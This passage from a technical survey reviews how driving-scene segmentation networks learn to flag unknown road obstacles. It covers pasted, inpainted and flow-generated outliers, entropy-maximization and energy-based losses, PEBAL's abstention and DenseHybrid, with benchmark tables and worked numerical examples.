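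Fishyscapes allows another check because its Static part has pasted objects and its Lost and Found part has real ones. Tian and colleagues list a later detector from Bevandić's group, also trained with ImageNet outliers, with an FPR95 of 0.3% on Static and 19.0% on Lost and Found. Their own method has 1.7% and 7.6%, and the softmax entropy baseline has about 40 to 45% on both. Smaller objects and less familiar streets probably explain some of the trained detectors' gap, but a detector that reacts to pasting would produce the same pattern. Results on the 2019 Web editions had already suggested such a reaction, and Shoeb and colleagues left Static out of their survey because it may lead to overfitting to synthetic objects.

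If the network learns mainly from traces of pasting, the kind of object should hardly matter. Tian and colleagues varied the share of COCO classes that supplied the outliers and averaged the results over six random selections. With a single class (1%), the AP was 53.6% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and 85.8% on Static. With 75% of the classes, it was 57.9% and 91.9%. The single class was sometimes one that would never lie on a road, such as dining tables or clocks. The number of examples made little difference either. With a twentieth of the outlier samples, drawn from all classes, the AP was still 54.3% and 89.1%.

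Tian and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but shortcut learning would produce the same result, since a pasted clock and a pasted giraffe have similar edges. The results on Lost and Found are evidence against a pure shortcut, because the objects there are real and have no pasted edges. Without outlier training, a comparable score from the same network had an AP of only 16.1% on that dataset. Much of what the network learned from one class of pasted objects carried over to real boxes and toys.

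Some newer detectors are trained with cut-outs from ADE20K, which has a broader set of labelled classes than COCO. Hölle and colleagues point out that two of the leading detectors, EAM and UNO, also train on extra street images from Vistas, so it is unclear how much the broader outliers contributed to their high scores. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how the choice of outliers affects detection.

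### Painting objects into the scene

A generative model can avoid the worst mismatches between object and scene. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) built POC, a pipeline that paints an object into a street image. POC first uses a text-prompted segmentation model to find a suitable area, usually "the road", and picks a region of random size and position inside it. The image generator Stable Diffusion then repaints a square around that region from a prompt such as "A good photo of" followed by the object's name.

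The segmentation model then looks for the object in the repainted area. The object's outline becomes the unknown label, and if the model finds no object, the pipeline discards the image. Finally, the pipeline blends the object into the original photograph with a soft-edged mask, which undoes unwanted changes, for example to lane markings, but keeps some of the shadows and reflections next to the object.

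The painted objects match the light of the scene, even at night. Their sizes are also more sensible: a bird comes out smaller than a rubbish bin in the same region, though objects tend to fill the space they get. Guiding the position made a modest difference to realism, because the road fills so much of a typical image that a random position is often plausible. Human judges preferred the guided position in 43% of cases and a random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest.

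De Jorge and colleagues compared painting with pasting by fine-tuning three existing detectors with their default settings and changing only the outlier images. Two of the detectors, Mask2Anomaly and RbA, use networks that label whole regions, and the third, RPL, adds a trained module to a frozen network. In the table, "painted, COCO" uses the same object classes as the pasted version, and "painted, street" uses 25 objects likely to appear on a street. All figures are AP in percent.

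| Test set | Detector | No outliers | Pasted, COCO | Painted, COCO | Painted, street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Mask2Anomaly | 36.8 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| | RPL | 1.6 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| | RbA | 61.0 | 70.9 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| Obstacle track | Mask2Anomaly | 73.6 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| | RPL | 45.2 | 94.3 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| | RbA | 95.9 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

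On Lost and Found, painting objects of the same classes into the images instead of pasting them raised AP by 8 to 11 points. It made little difference on the obstacle track and lowered AP for all three detectors on the anomaly track. The largest drop was for RPL, from 78.3% to 68.0%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the anomaly track's web photographs look too unlike Cityscapes for the added realism to help. Object position may also contribute, since POC puts everything except birds on the road, while the anomaly track has unknown objects anywhere in the scene.

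Street objects had no consistent advantage over COCO classes, which include many household items. But the COCO set was more varied, which de Jorge and colleagues think may have made up for its less plausible objects. The experiment also can't separate the effects of softer edges, better lighting and better position, because painting changes all three at once.

Painted objects could leave traces too. De Jorge and colleagues therefore built test sets that contain painted cars and people as well as painted unknown objects, so that flagging everything synthetic does not improve a detector's score. On the Cityscapes version, Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 35.4% before outlier training, 93.9% after training on pasted COCO objects and 94.7% after training on painted ones. Pasted objects were almost as useful as painted ones, although the test objects had no cut-out edges. This is stronger evidence than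 the class experiment that networks trained on pasted objects learn more than how to recognize pasting.

Newer image generators won't necessarily supply better outliers. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), which is not about driving, reports that the stronger models Flux and Qwen Image favour visual fidelity for objects that suit the scene, but are worse at adding objects that don't belong there and offer less control over placement. The project used Stable Diffusion instead.

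### Outliers without outside data

Outliers can also come from the street images themselves. Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, generate them with a normalizing flow, a network that converts an image patch $x$ into a block of numbers $z$ of the same size through reversible steps. Run backwards, the flow turns random numbers into a new patch of any chosen size. Reversibility also gives the probability density of any patch,

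$$p(x) = p(z)\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $p(z)$ is a Gaussian distribution and the determinant measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

Each training step pastes a generated rectangular patch at a random position in a street image. The segmentation network learns to be uncertain inside the patch and to label everything else as usual. The flow that generates the patches trains at the same time, with two opposing losses. One raises the probability of the piece of street that the patch covered, which makes the generated patches more like real streets. The other favours patches on which the segmentation network is uncertain, which makes them less like the known classes. Together, the losses should keep the patches near the border of the training data.

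*Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues, 2024) presents the later version, NFlowJS. Its rectangular patches are 16 to 216 pixels on a side and show abstract shapes that resemble road, sky, cars and buildings. They vary less than the objects in ImageNet or COCO. Label conflict also occurs here, in a new form, because the flow sometimes generates patches that look like ordinary street. NFlowJS therefore uses a loss that penalises confident predictions on the patches only mildly.

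Grcić and colleagues argue for generated outliers mainly on the grounds that real ones inflate test results. A detector does better on test objects that resemble its training outliers, and researchers competing on a benchmark may gradually choose outliers that suit the benchmark. Chan and colleagues acknowledge such a resemblance in their own data, where the training photographs include cats and the test images include dogs.

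In an experiment on aerial photographs, Grcić and colleagues replaced the generated patches with ADE20K cut-outs and changed nothing else in the method. The generated patches worked better, and the researchers attribute this to the cut-outs' different camera perspective. This advantage may not hold for street scenes, where cut-outs and test objects are both seen from roughly eye level.

NFlowJS has a higher AP than Chan and colleagues' network, which was trained with COCO photographs, on two of three road test sets. It scores 85.5% against 85.1% on the obstacle track and 89.3% against 77.9% on the filtered Lost and Found, but 56.9% against 85.5% on the anomaly track. The two methods use different segmentation networks, and Grcić and colleagues trained on three street datasets instead of Cityscapes alone, so the outlier source is not the only difference. Still, abstract patches may prepare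 a network better for a small box on plain asphalt than for a large animal in a varied scene.

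## Training for uncertain output on outliers

The simplest way to use outlier images is to train the network to give every known class the same probability on them. The network keeps its 19 outputs, and the anomaly score is still their entropy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named this approach in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and worked mostly on classifiers that assign one label to a whole image or text.

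Hendrycks and colleagues first trained each classifier as usual, then continued for a few epochs on a mix of ordinary and outlier examples. They added a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss, which for each outlier was the average of $-\log p_k$ over all classes $k$. Kimin Lee and colleagues had already used this penalty, but on artificially generated images rather than large collections of real ones.

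One classifier trained with outlier exposure sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Its training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. Training on these outliers cut its FPR95 on outliers from other datasets, such as textures and house numbers, from 34.9% to 9.5%, and raised its AP from 59.2% to 90.5%. A random score would have an AP of about 17%. The classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10 barely changed, rising from 5.16% to 5.27%. When the outliers were present from the start of training, the FPR95 was 6.15% and the error rate was 4.26%.

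The training outliers could be unlike the test outliers, but they had to be varied. A classifier for house numbers became better at flagging emojis when trained with everyday photographs as outliers. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an AP of 78.5% with outliers from 10 classes of a related dataset and 85.1% with 30 classes, and more classes added little. Noisy copies of the training images did not help, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

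The method did not help when the unknown images looked like the known ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a classifier of 365 kinds of scene on 69 other kinds, and FPR95 was about 87% with or without outlier training. An odd vehicle that resembles a truck could pose the same problem on the road. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried an extra "reject" class, the counterpart of a void class, and found it less competitive than uniform output.

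### The loss on a single pixel

Chan and colleagues brought this training to road scenes in their entropy-maximization work. Their total loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\log p_k\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pixels and $y$ is the correct class of a known pixel. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a uniform distribution, in which each class has a probability of 1/19.

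Minimising the second term maximises entropy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $-\log p_k$ over the 19 classes is at least $-\log$ of the average probability, which is always 1/19. The term's minimum is therefore $\ln 19$, about 2.94, and it occurs only when all 19 probabilities are equal. Entropy reaches its maximum, also $\ln 19$, at the same point. Chan and colleagues divide the entropy by $\ln 19$ to get a normalised score between 0 and 1.

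Suppose the network gives a pixel on a fallen mattress 95% for road and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other 18 classes, about 0.28% each. The outlier loss is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.95 - 18 \ln 0.0028}{19} \approx 5.58.$$

The normalised entropy is only 0.12. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 18 classes to which the network assigns almost no probability, because $-\ln p$ grows quickly as $p$ approaches zero.

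The slope of the outlier loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/19$, and training moves each logit in the opposite direction. The slope for the road logit is $0.95 - 0.053$, or about 0.90, so training lowers it. The slope for each of the other 18 logits is about $-0.05$, so training raises them. The slopes add up to zero, so training narrows the gaps between the logits without directly changing their average. Every slope reaches zero when each class has a probability of 1/19.

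Maximising the entropy directly would also lead to a uniform output, but with different gradients. On the mattress pixel, the gradient lowering the road logit would be only 0.28. If the network assigned road a probability of 99.99%, that gradient would shrink to about 0.001, while the gradient from Chan and colleagues' uniform-output loss would grow to 0.95. Their loss therefore most strongly corrects confident mistakes, which are the dangerous ones for a vehicle.

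### Detection after retraining

Chan and colleagues started from the DeepLabv3+ network they had used in their void-pixel experiment. They trained it for four epochs on the mix described earlier, 297 filtered COCO photographs to 2,975 Cityscapes images, using square crops of 480 pixels and a $\lambda$ of 0.9. If this weight applies image by image, the two datasets have nearly equal total weight, at 0.9 × 297 for COCO and 0.1 × 2,975 for Cityscapes.

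The training raised uncertainty much more on real obstacles than on the road. In Lost and Found, the median normalised entropy of obstacle pixels rose from 0.29 to 0.59, about as uncertain as an even split among six classes, while the median for road pixels stayed close to zero. On objects pasted into Fishyscapes images, the median reached 0.87, equivalent to an even split among 13 classes.

*Neural Network Meta Classifier* (Runtas and Petković, 2024) later repeated the training with the same network and settings. The table shows both groups' results, in percent, before and after outlier training. DualGCN is a smaller segmentation network that Chan and colleagues retrained for comparison. All results use softmax entropy as the anomaly score.

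| Experiment | Network | Test images | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | DeepLabv3+ | Lost and Found | 46 → 76 | 35 → 9 |
| | DeepLabv3+ | Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 28 → 81 | 18 → 5 |
| | DualGCN | Lost and Found | 36 → 51 | 30 → 12 |
| | DualGCN | Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 7 → 38 | 46 → 21 |
| Runtas and Petković | DeepLabv3+ | Lost and Found | 46 → 75 | 35 → 15 |
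| | DeepLabv3+ | Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 25 → 64 | 19 → 17 |

The rerun largely reproduced the gain in AP on Lost and Found. The results on pasted objects were weaker, and FPR95 there hardly changed, even though Runtas and Petković reported the best of many training runs. Their results also depended on which COCO photographs they used. AP on Lost and Found was 78% with photographs in which outlier objects fill at most a fifth of the image, but 48%, barely better than without outlier training, when they fill at least four fifths. Runtas and Petković suspect that the photographs with the smaller outlier area help because their objects have clearer outlines.

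Shoeb and colleagues tested the method in 2025 on their newer DINOv2 network, again with COCO outliers. On the filtered Lost and Found, the AP of softmax entropy rose from 36.9% to 85.4%, and FPR95 fell from 14.9% to 1.2%. On the obstacle track, AP rose from 42.7% to 81.5%. The training lowered mIoU by about two points, compared with about one for Chan and colleagues' main network.

Part of the 48-point gain on Lost and Found did not require outliers, since the network's largest raw logit reached 60.2% there without them. The largest logit had no such advantage on the obstacle track, so the full gain there came from training. The stronger network did no better on that track than the old one, the retrained DeepLabv3+, which had an AP of 85.1%.

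The method also did well at detecting whole objects in the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. On the anomaly track, Chan and colleagues found that the retrained network missed 85 of 262 objects and produced 413 false patches, while plain softmax missed 204 and produced 681. On the obstacle track, misses fell from 255 to 136 out of 388 objects, and false patches fell from 1,494 to 151.

Entropy training remained competitive with some newer designs on road obstacles. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) compares it with the mask-based detector Mask2Anomaly on the benchmark's small validation sets. Entropy training had a higher AP on the 30 obstacle images, 94.4% against 88.6%, but a much lower AP on the ten anomaly images, 80.7% against 94.5%.

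### Discarding false detections

Chan and colleagues treat each connected patch of pixels with entropy above a threshold as one detection. At a low threshold of 0.3 normalised entropy, the retrained network missed only 191 objects in Lost and Found but produced 8,068 false detections.

The second step, meta classification, removes false patches without changing the segmentation network. It computes 83 numbers for each patch from the softmax output, including the average entropy and how much it varies within the patch, the patch's size and position, and the classes predicted around it. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these numbers into an estimated probability that the patch overlaps a real unknown object. If it predicts no overlap, the system discards the patch. A single shared pixel counts as overlap, so a patch can be counted as correct even if it covers hardly any of the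 object.

Chan and colleagues report that the full method reduces detection errors by 52%, from 1,242 to 598. Outlier training accounts for the smaller part of this reduction, and the table shows the two steps separately. The first three rows use the threshold with the fewest errors among those Chan and colleagues considered acceptable for ordinary segmentation. The last row uses their chosen threshold of 0.3, although 0.5 would have given six fewer errors.

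| Method | Threshold | False detections | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Outlier training only | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Filter only | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Outlier training and filter | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The filter alone cuts errors by 43%, and outlier training alone cuts them by 24%. Adding outlier training to the filter removes another 116 errors. This reduction comes entirely from fewer false alarms, since the number of missed objects rises slightly. Chan and colleagues also highlight the fall in missed objects from 1,084 to 308. The filter also produces nearly all of this fall, because it makes a lower threshold usable. Outlier training matters more at higher thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, with the filter on, it reduces missed objects from 686 to 447.

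At a threshold of 0.3, the filter removes 7,778 of the retrained network's false detections but causes 117 more objects to be missed. The test probably overstates how well the filter would work on an unfamiliar street. Chan and colleagues trained the filter on all patches but one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for every patch in the Lost and Found test set. The 1,203 test images are closely spaced video frames from only 13 scenes, so the training patches often included the same obstacle or false alarm from a neighbouring frame.

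The same concern applies to the small neural network that Runtas and Petković used in place of the logistic regression. It distinguished false detections from true ones better, with an AP of 84% against 68% for logistic regression in their rerun. But it has 17,176 weights instead of 76, and they trained it on the same test set at a threshold of 0.7. In Chan and colleagues' run, only 135 false detections remained at that threshold, which is very few examples for so many weights.

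### Borders, ambiguous pixels and rare classes

The retrained network had a much higher false-positive rate when the evaluation covered more than the road. In the benchmark run by Chan and colleagues, its FPR95 was 9.7% on Lost and Found, which counts false alarms only on the road, about 15% of the image. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which covers most of the scene, it was 37.7%, only slightly better than the 40.5% for maximum softmax probability. AP improved much more there, from 5.6% to 44.3%. The training had moved many obstacle pixels to the top of the ranking, but more than a third of the known pixels still scored higher than the hardest 5% of obstacle pixels.

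A network with a void class had a lower FPR95 (15.3%) on the same images, but its AP was only 11.7%. The lower FPR95 fits the earlier suggestion that a separate output can stay low on ambiguous pixels where entropy is high. The evidence is mixed, however, because when the evaluation covered only the road, the void class had an FPR95 of 47.0%, far worse than entropy training.

Object borders cause some false alarms. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a follow-up by the group behind the entropy method, gives high uncertainty at borders as one reason softmax scores transfer poorly from whole images to pixels. If a pixel on a kerb gets 50% for road and 50% for sidewalk, its normalised entropy is 0.24, below a threshold of 0.3. If both shares drop to 45% and the other 17 classes split the remaining 10%, the entropy rises to 0.42 and the pixel is flagged, even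 though both leading labels are reasonable.

A higher threshold would exclude this pixel but soon lose detections, because about half of the obstacle pixels in Lost and Found score below 0.59 even after retraining. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) handles borders differently. It uses a score based on the largest logit and repeatedly replaces the scores of border pixels with values from neighbouring pixels away from the border. Unlike the logistic regression, this requires no labelled obstacles.

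Smoothing can't help when a whole object is ambiguous. Shoeb and colleagues argue that entropy has this weakness because it mixes uncertainty from a lack of training data with uncertainty from the image itself. In their view, outlier training shifts uncertainty from the data to the image, since the network has now been trained on such objects and has learned that no single label fits. This makes entropy a more reliable signal, but they ask whether such objects are then still unknown to the network. They also worry that too much exposure to outliers could blur the distinction between known and unknown objects.

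Rare known classes are especially at risk of being flagged as unknown. Hölle and colleagues argue that this often happens with methods of this kind, because the network is uncertain about those classes too. The loss suggests how this could happen. If the network cannot distinguish some bicycle pixels from some outlier pixels, and each group has half of the training weight, the total loss is lowest when the network assigns about 53% to bicycle and about 2.6% to every other class. This gives a normalised entropy of 0.70. For a common class with nine times the weight of the similar-looking outliers, the entropy would be only 0.20. Bicycle is still the most probable class, so the false alarm does not lower mIoU as long as the predicted labels come only from the known classes.

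## Energy, abstention and density losses

Entropy training still leaves high scores on ambiguous but harmless pixels, such as those on a kerb. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, is another possible sign of an unknown object. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score based on that level, the free energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

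Large logits give a low energy, so a high energy means that no class has much support.

### What energy adds to softmax

The earlier three-class example had logits of 10, 4 and 3 in one case and 1, −5 and −6 in the other. Softmax gives road 99.7% both times, but the energy is −10.0 for the larger logits and −1.0 for the smaller ones. Adding the same number to every logit lowers the energy by that number. A kerb pixel with logits of 10, 10 and 3 has high entropy, but its energy is −10.7, even lower than the clear road pixel's −10.0.

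Liu and colleagues also show why confidence reflects the difference in energy between known and unknown images poorly. The logarithm of the confidence, which is the highest class probability, equals the energy plus the largest logit. Known images tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two differences partly cancel. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a photograph from that dataset a confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99, although their energies were −11.2 and −7.1.

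Ordinary training doesn't guarantee an energy gap between known and unknown objects. Cross-entropy stays the same when all of a pixel's logits shift by the same amount, so it doesn't directly push logits down on unknown objects. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of known examples by raising the correct logit, but this doesn't establish what happens to the energy of unknown ones.

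In tests on CIFAR-10, energy worked better than softmax confidence. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the share of outlier images that passed as known fell from 51.0% with confidence to 33.0% with energy, averaged over six outlier collections and without any retraining. This measure swaps the roles of known and unknown in the FPR95 used for road scenes.

In road scenes, energy is little better than the largest logit. On Lost and Found, Tian and colleagues report an AP of 66.4% for energy and 65.5% for the largest logit, both well above softmax entropy. The two scores are close because the negative energy exceeds the largest logit by at most ln 19, or about 2.9, and by almost nothing when one class dominates.

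### A loss with two energy margins

Outlier training can create the gap that ordinary training leaves to chance. Liu and colleagues add a squared hinge loss to the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\max(0,\, E - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E)^2\big].$$

The loss penalises known examples with an energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with an energy below the higher value $m_{\text{out}}$. Tian and colleagues use −12 and −6 for these margins in road scenes. At an energy of −10, the loss is then $2^2 = 4$ for a known pixel and $4^2 = 16$ for an outlier pixel. An outlier at −5 has zero loss, so training stops raising its energy.

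Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between known and outlier energies, but the energies themselves did not stabilise even when the difference did. Two absolute margins solve this problem but have to suit the network's range of logits. For laser scans, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead compares two groups of logits, so adding the same amount to every logit has no effect. The exact margins made little difference to Tian and colleagues' full method, whose AP on Lost and Found stayed between 76.9% and 78.3% over a wide range of values.

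This loss changes the logits differently from the uniform-output loss in the previous section. The slope of the energy with respect to logit $k$ is $-p_k$, so raising the energy lowers every logit in proportion to its probability. If the network assigns a mattress pixel a 95% probability of being road, the loss mainly lowers the road logit. The uniform-output loss also lowers that logit, but it raises the other 18. With the energy loss, the network can still label the mattress "road" with high confidence while the pixel's high energy marks it as unknown.

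Liu and colleagues compared the uniform-output loss with the energy loss, using the same outliers and training settings. On CIFAR-10, 8.5% of outliers passed as known with the uniform-output loss and 3.3% with the energy loss. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 58.1% and 47.6%.

*Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) tested the hinge loss on a driving-perception network, with COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes images. The table compares the hinge loss with scores that need no outlier training and with Chan and colleagues' entropy training. Figures are AP / FPR95 in percent, and the Fishyscapes columns refer to its public validation images.

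| Training and score | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, entropy | 10.4 / 40.3 | 26.8 / 23.3 | 17.0 / 71.1 |
| No outliers, energy | 16.1 / 41.8 | 41.7 / 17.8 | 19.5 / 70.2 |
| Entropy training | 41.3 / 37.7 | 72.9 / 13.6 | – |
| Hinge energy loss | 45.6 / 8.2 | 89.1 / 2.6 | 32.6 / 53.0 |

Energy training has only a slightly higher AP than entropy training on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but its FPR95 is less than a quarter as high. The lower FPR95 fits the kerb example, because this test set also counts false alarms on borders and buildings. But the two runs differ in more than the loss. Chan and colleagues trained the whole network on whole photographs, whereas Choi and colleagues pasted objects and updated only the classification layers.

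Tian and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they used pasted objects in both cases. On Lost and Found, AP was about one point higher with the hinge loss than with an entropy loss and an extra class, but FPR95 was about one point worse. Energy had no clear advantage there, perhaps because the scored road area contains few of the ambiguous borders where energy should help.

### Abstaining at a price

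PEBAL, Tian and colleagues' full method, adds a twentieth output that lets the network abstain from choosing a known class. The idea comes from Deep Gamblers, an earlier image classifier that treats a prediction as a bet. The network divides one unit of probability among the 19 classes and a reserve. The amount on the correct class $y$ counts in full, while the reserve counts only after division by a penalty $a$:

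$$\text{loss} = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{20}}{a}\right).$$

(Tian and colleagues print logits in place of these probabilities, but the logarithm would then be undefined for many pixels.)

If the network puts everything in the reserve, the loss is $\ln a$. Deep Gamblers uses one fixed penalty for all examples. Tian and colleagues considered this too crude for street scenes, where pixels differ greatly between near and distant objects, or between the middle of an object and its edge. They compute a separate penalty for each pixel from the energy of its 19 known logits:

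$$a = E(x)^2.$$

At an energy of −10, the penalty is 100 and complete abstention gives a loss of 4.6. At −1, the penalty is 1 and complete abstention gives a loss of zero. Splitting the probability evenly over the 19 classes gives a loss of 2.9 at both energies, so abstaining gives the lower loss only where the energy is already high.

Tian and colleagues set all 20 labels to one for outlier pixels, which have no correct known class. The loss on these pixels then falls as their energy rises, because the reserve gets more weight. Training could also reduce the loss on difficult known pixels in this way, by raising their energy until abstention carried little penalty. PEBAL's hinge loss discourages this by penalising known pixels whose energy is above −12, the value at which $a$ is 144.

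Abstention and a void class both use a twentieth output, but they train it differently. With a void class, "void" is the correct answer on outlier pixels and always wrong on known ones. In PEBAL, the loss gives partial credit for abstaining on known pixels too, with a penalty that depends on each pixel's energy. A void-class network scores anomalies by the probability of the twentieth output, whereas PEBAL scores them by the energy of the 19 known logits and needs the abstention output only during training.

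Two further loss terms encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar energies and keep high scores sparse. Tian and colleagues also smooth the final energy map. They train only the last classification block for 20 epochs. This block has 1.3 million weights, compared with the 137.1 million that Chan and colleagues' entropy method retrains. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, PEBAL depends on features that the network already computes and can't learn a new one for, say, the texture of a cardboard box.

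The next table shows how much each part contributes on Lost and Found. All rows use pasted COCO objects.

| Training loss | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class with entropy loss | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Hinge energy loss | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Abstention with an energy-based penalty, plus hinge loss | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| The same, plus smoothness and sparsity | 78.3% | 0.8% |

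Even with a fixed penalty, abstention halves the FPR95 of the two simpler losses. The table has no row for an energy-based penalty without the hinge loss, so it does not separate the effect of per-pixel penalties from the effect of combining the losses.

PEBAL did less well on RoadAnomaly, with an AP of 45.1% and an FPR95 of 44.6%. With a smaller network, AP rose to 62.4% and FPR95 fell to 28.3%, so the choice of network had a larger effect on RoadAnomaly than any single part of the loss had on Lost and Found. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weaker on this more varied dataset.

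### DenseHybrid: density and outlier probability in one score

Energy can also be read as a statement about probability density, that is, how common a piece of image is among the known data. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, treat the exponential of each logit as the joint density of image and label, up to an unknown constant $Z$. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone:

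$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)} = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}.$$

Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ gives back the ordinary softmax, so the classifier itself does not change.

DenseHybrid combines this density with a small extra branch that estimates $P(\text{out}\mid x)$, the probability that a pixel belongs to an outlier. The anomaly score is the logarithm of their ratio:

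$$s(x) = \ln \frac{P(\text{out}\mid x)}{p(x)} = \ln P(\text{out}\mid x) + E(x) + \ln Z.$$

$Z$ is the same for every pixel and does not affect the ranking, so Grcić and colleagues drop it. The remaining score is the energy plus the logarithm of the outlier probability, and a high value of either term can rank a mattress above the road. A road pixel with an energy of −12 and an outlier probability of 1% scores −16.6. If the branch misses a mattress pixel and gives it 1% too, an energy of −6 raises its score to −10.6. If the branch gives the mattress pixel 90% but its energy is −12, it scores −12.1.

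The two estimates should fail in different places. The outlier branch learns a boundary between known pixels and the training outliers. In regions that no training outlier covers, the boundary is unconstrained, so a new object can fall on the known side. A density model tends to spread probability too widely around the known data and can assign some unknown objects a higher likelihood than ordinary streets. Grcić and colleagues illustrate both failures with points on a plane, where the combined score separates known points from new ones better than either estimate alone.

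The estimates in the actual network are less independent than this suggests. They share most of their features and learn from the same pasted outliers. Cross-entropy also leaves the overall level of the logits free, so the "density" means little until another loss shapes it. The full loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ln p_y + \ln P(\text{in}\mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\ln P(\text{out}\mid x) + E(x)\big],$$

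where $P(\text{in}\mid x) = 1 - P(\text{out}\mid x)$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the outliers. The last term raises the energy on outliers. Unlike the hinge loss, it has no margin at which the pressure stops. Known pixels have no density term of their own, because cross-entropy already raises the correct logit.

On the Fishyscapes validation images, the density accounted for most of the detection performance. On Lost and Found, the outlier branch alone had an AP of 42.9% and an FPR95 of 42.1%. The density alone had 60.5% and 7.4%, and the two combined had 63.8% and 6.1%. The combination's 3.3-point gain in AP over the density alone is not much larger than the variation between training epochs, which was nearly 3 points. On Static, the gain was 5.8 points and the variation was smaller, which is better evidence that the outlier branch improves detection.

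DenseHybrid detected distant obstacles well. On Lost and Found, its AP fell only from 90.7% at 5–10 metres to 82.1% at 45–50 metres, though its FPR95 rose from 0.3% to 6.3%. The FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability rose from 16.4% to 45.3% over the same range. DenseHybrid added 2.8 milliseconds to the 61 milliseconds the segmentation network took to process a two-megapixel image.

The same loss also works with outliers from a normalizing flow, but less well. On StreetHazards, a simulated driving dataset, *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data* (2023) reports 16.7% AP with generated outliers, compared with 30.2% for DenseHybrid with ADE20K cut-outs. The 2023 model's segmentation network was also less accurate, so the outliers may not explain the whole gap. Removing the energy term from that model's training lowered AP by only one point.

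### Unequal outliers and outliers from the street itself

Choi and colleagues noticed that a trained network does not spread pasted outliers evenly over the known classes. It mistakes many more of them for common classes such as road than for rare ones. They first ran the network on 10,000 composite images and counted the share $\pi_k$ of outlier pixels that it assigned to each class. They then gave each outlier pixel the weight

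$$Z = \sum_k p_k\,\frac{\pi_k^{\gamma}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly common classes dominate. (This $Z$ has nothing to do with DenseHybrid's constant.) The outlier part of the hinge loss becomes

$$Z \cdot \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} + \alpha Z - E)^2.$$

Choi and colleagues print the energy and the margin with opposite signs, which would penalise high-energy outliers, contradicting their stated aim. With their settings of $\gamma = 3$ and $\alpha = 5$, the loss depends strongly on which class the network predicts for an outlier. Suppose there are three classes and the network assigns them 60%, 30% and 10% of the outlier pixels. An outlier that it confidently places in the most common class has a $Z$ of 0.89, and its margin rises from −6 to −1.6. An outlier placed in the rarest class has a $Z$ of 0.004, so it has almost no effect on training. This could protect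 rare known classes such as bicycle, which entropy training tends to make look unknown, but the network also learns less about unknown objects that resemble them.

The weighting raised AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images from 45.6% to 54.6% with the plain hinge loss and from 58.8% to 67.1% with PEBAL. Choi and colleagues compared values of $\gamma$ on the same images, which may overstate the gains, but AP also rose on the hidden test images, from 44.2% to 51.8%. When they reversed the weighting in the plain hinge loss to favour rare classes, AP fell to 43.9% and FPR95 rose from 8.2% to 31.3%.

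*Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents SLEEG, which makes its outliers by cutting irregular patches from other Cityscapes images and pasting them at random. It uses no outside outlier data. Some patches fit where they land, so the method splits the pasted pixels by anomaly score and ignores those with lower scores. The segmentation network stays frozen while a small added head learns a correction to the network's energy and a known-or-unknown classification. The final score combines both.

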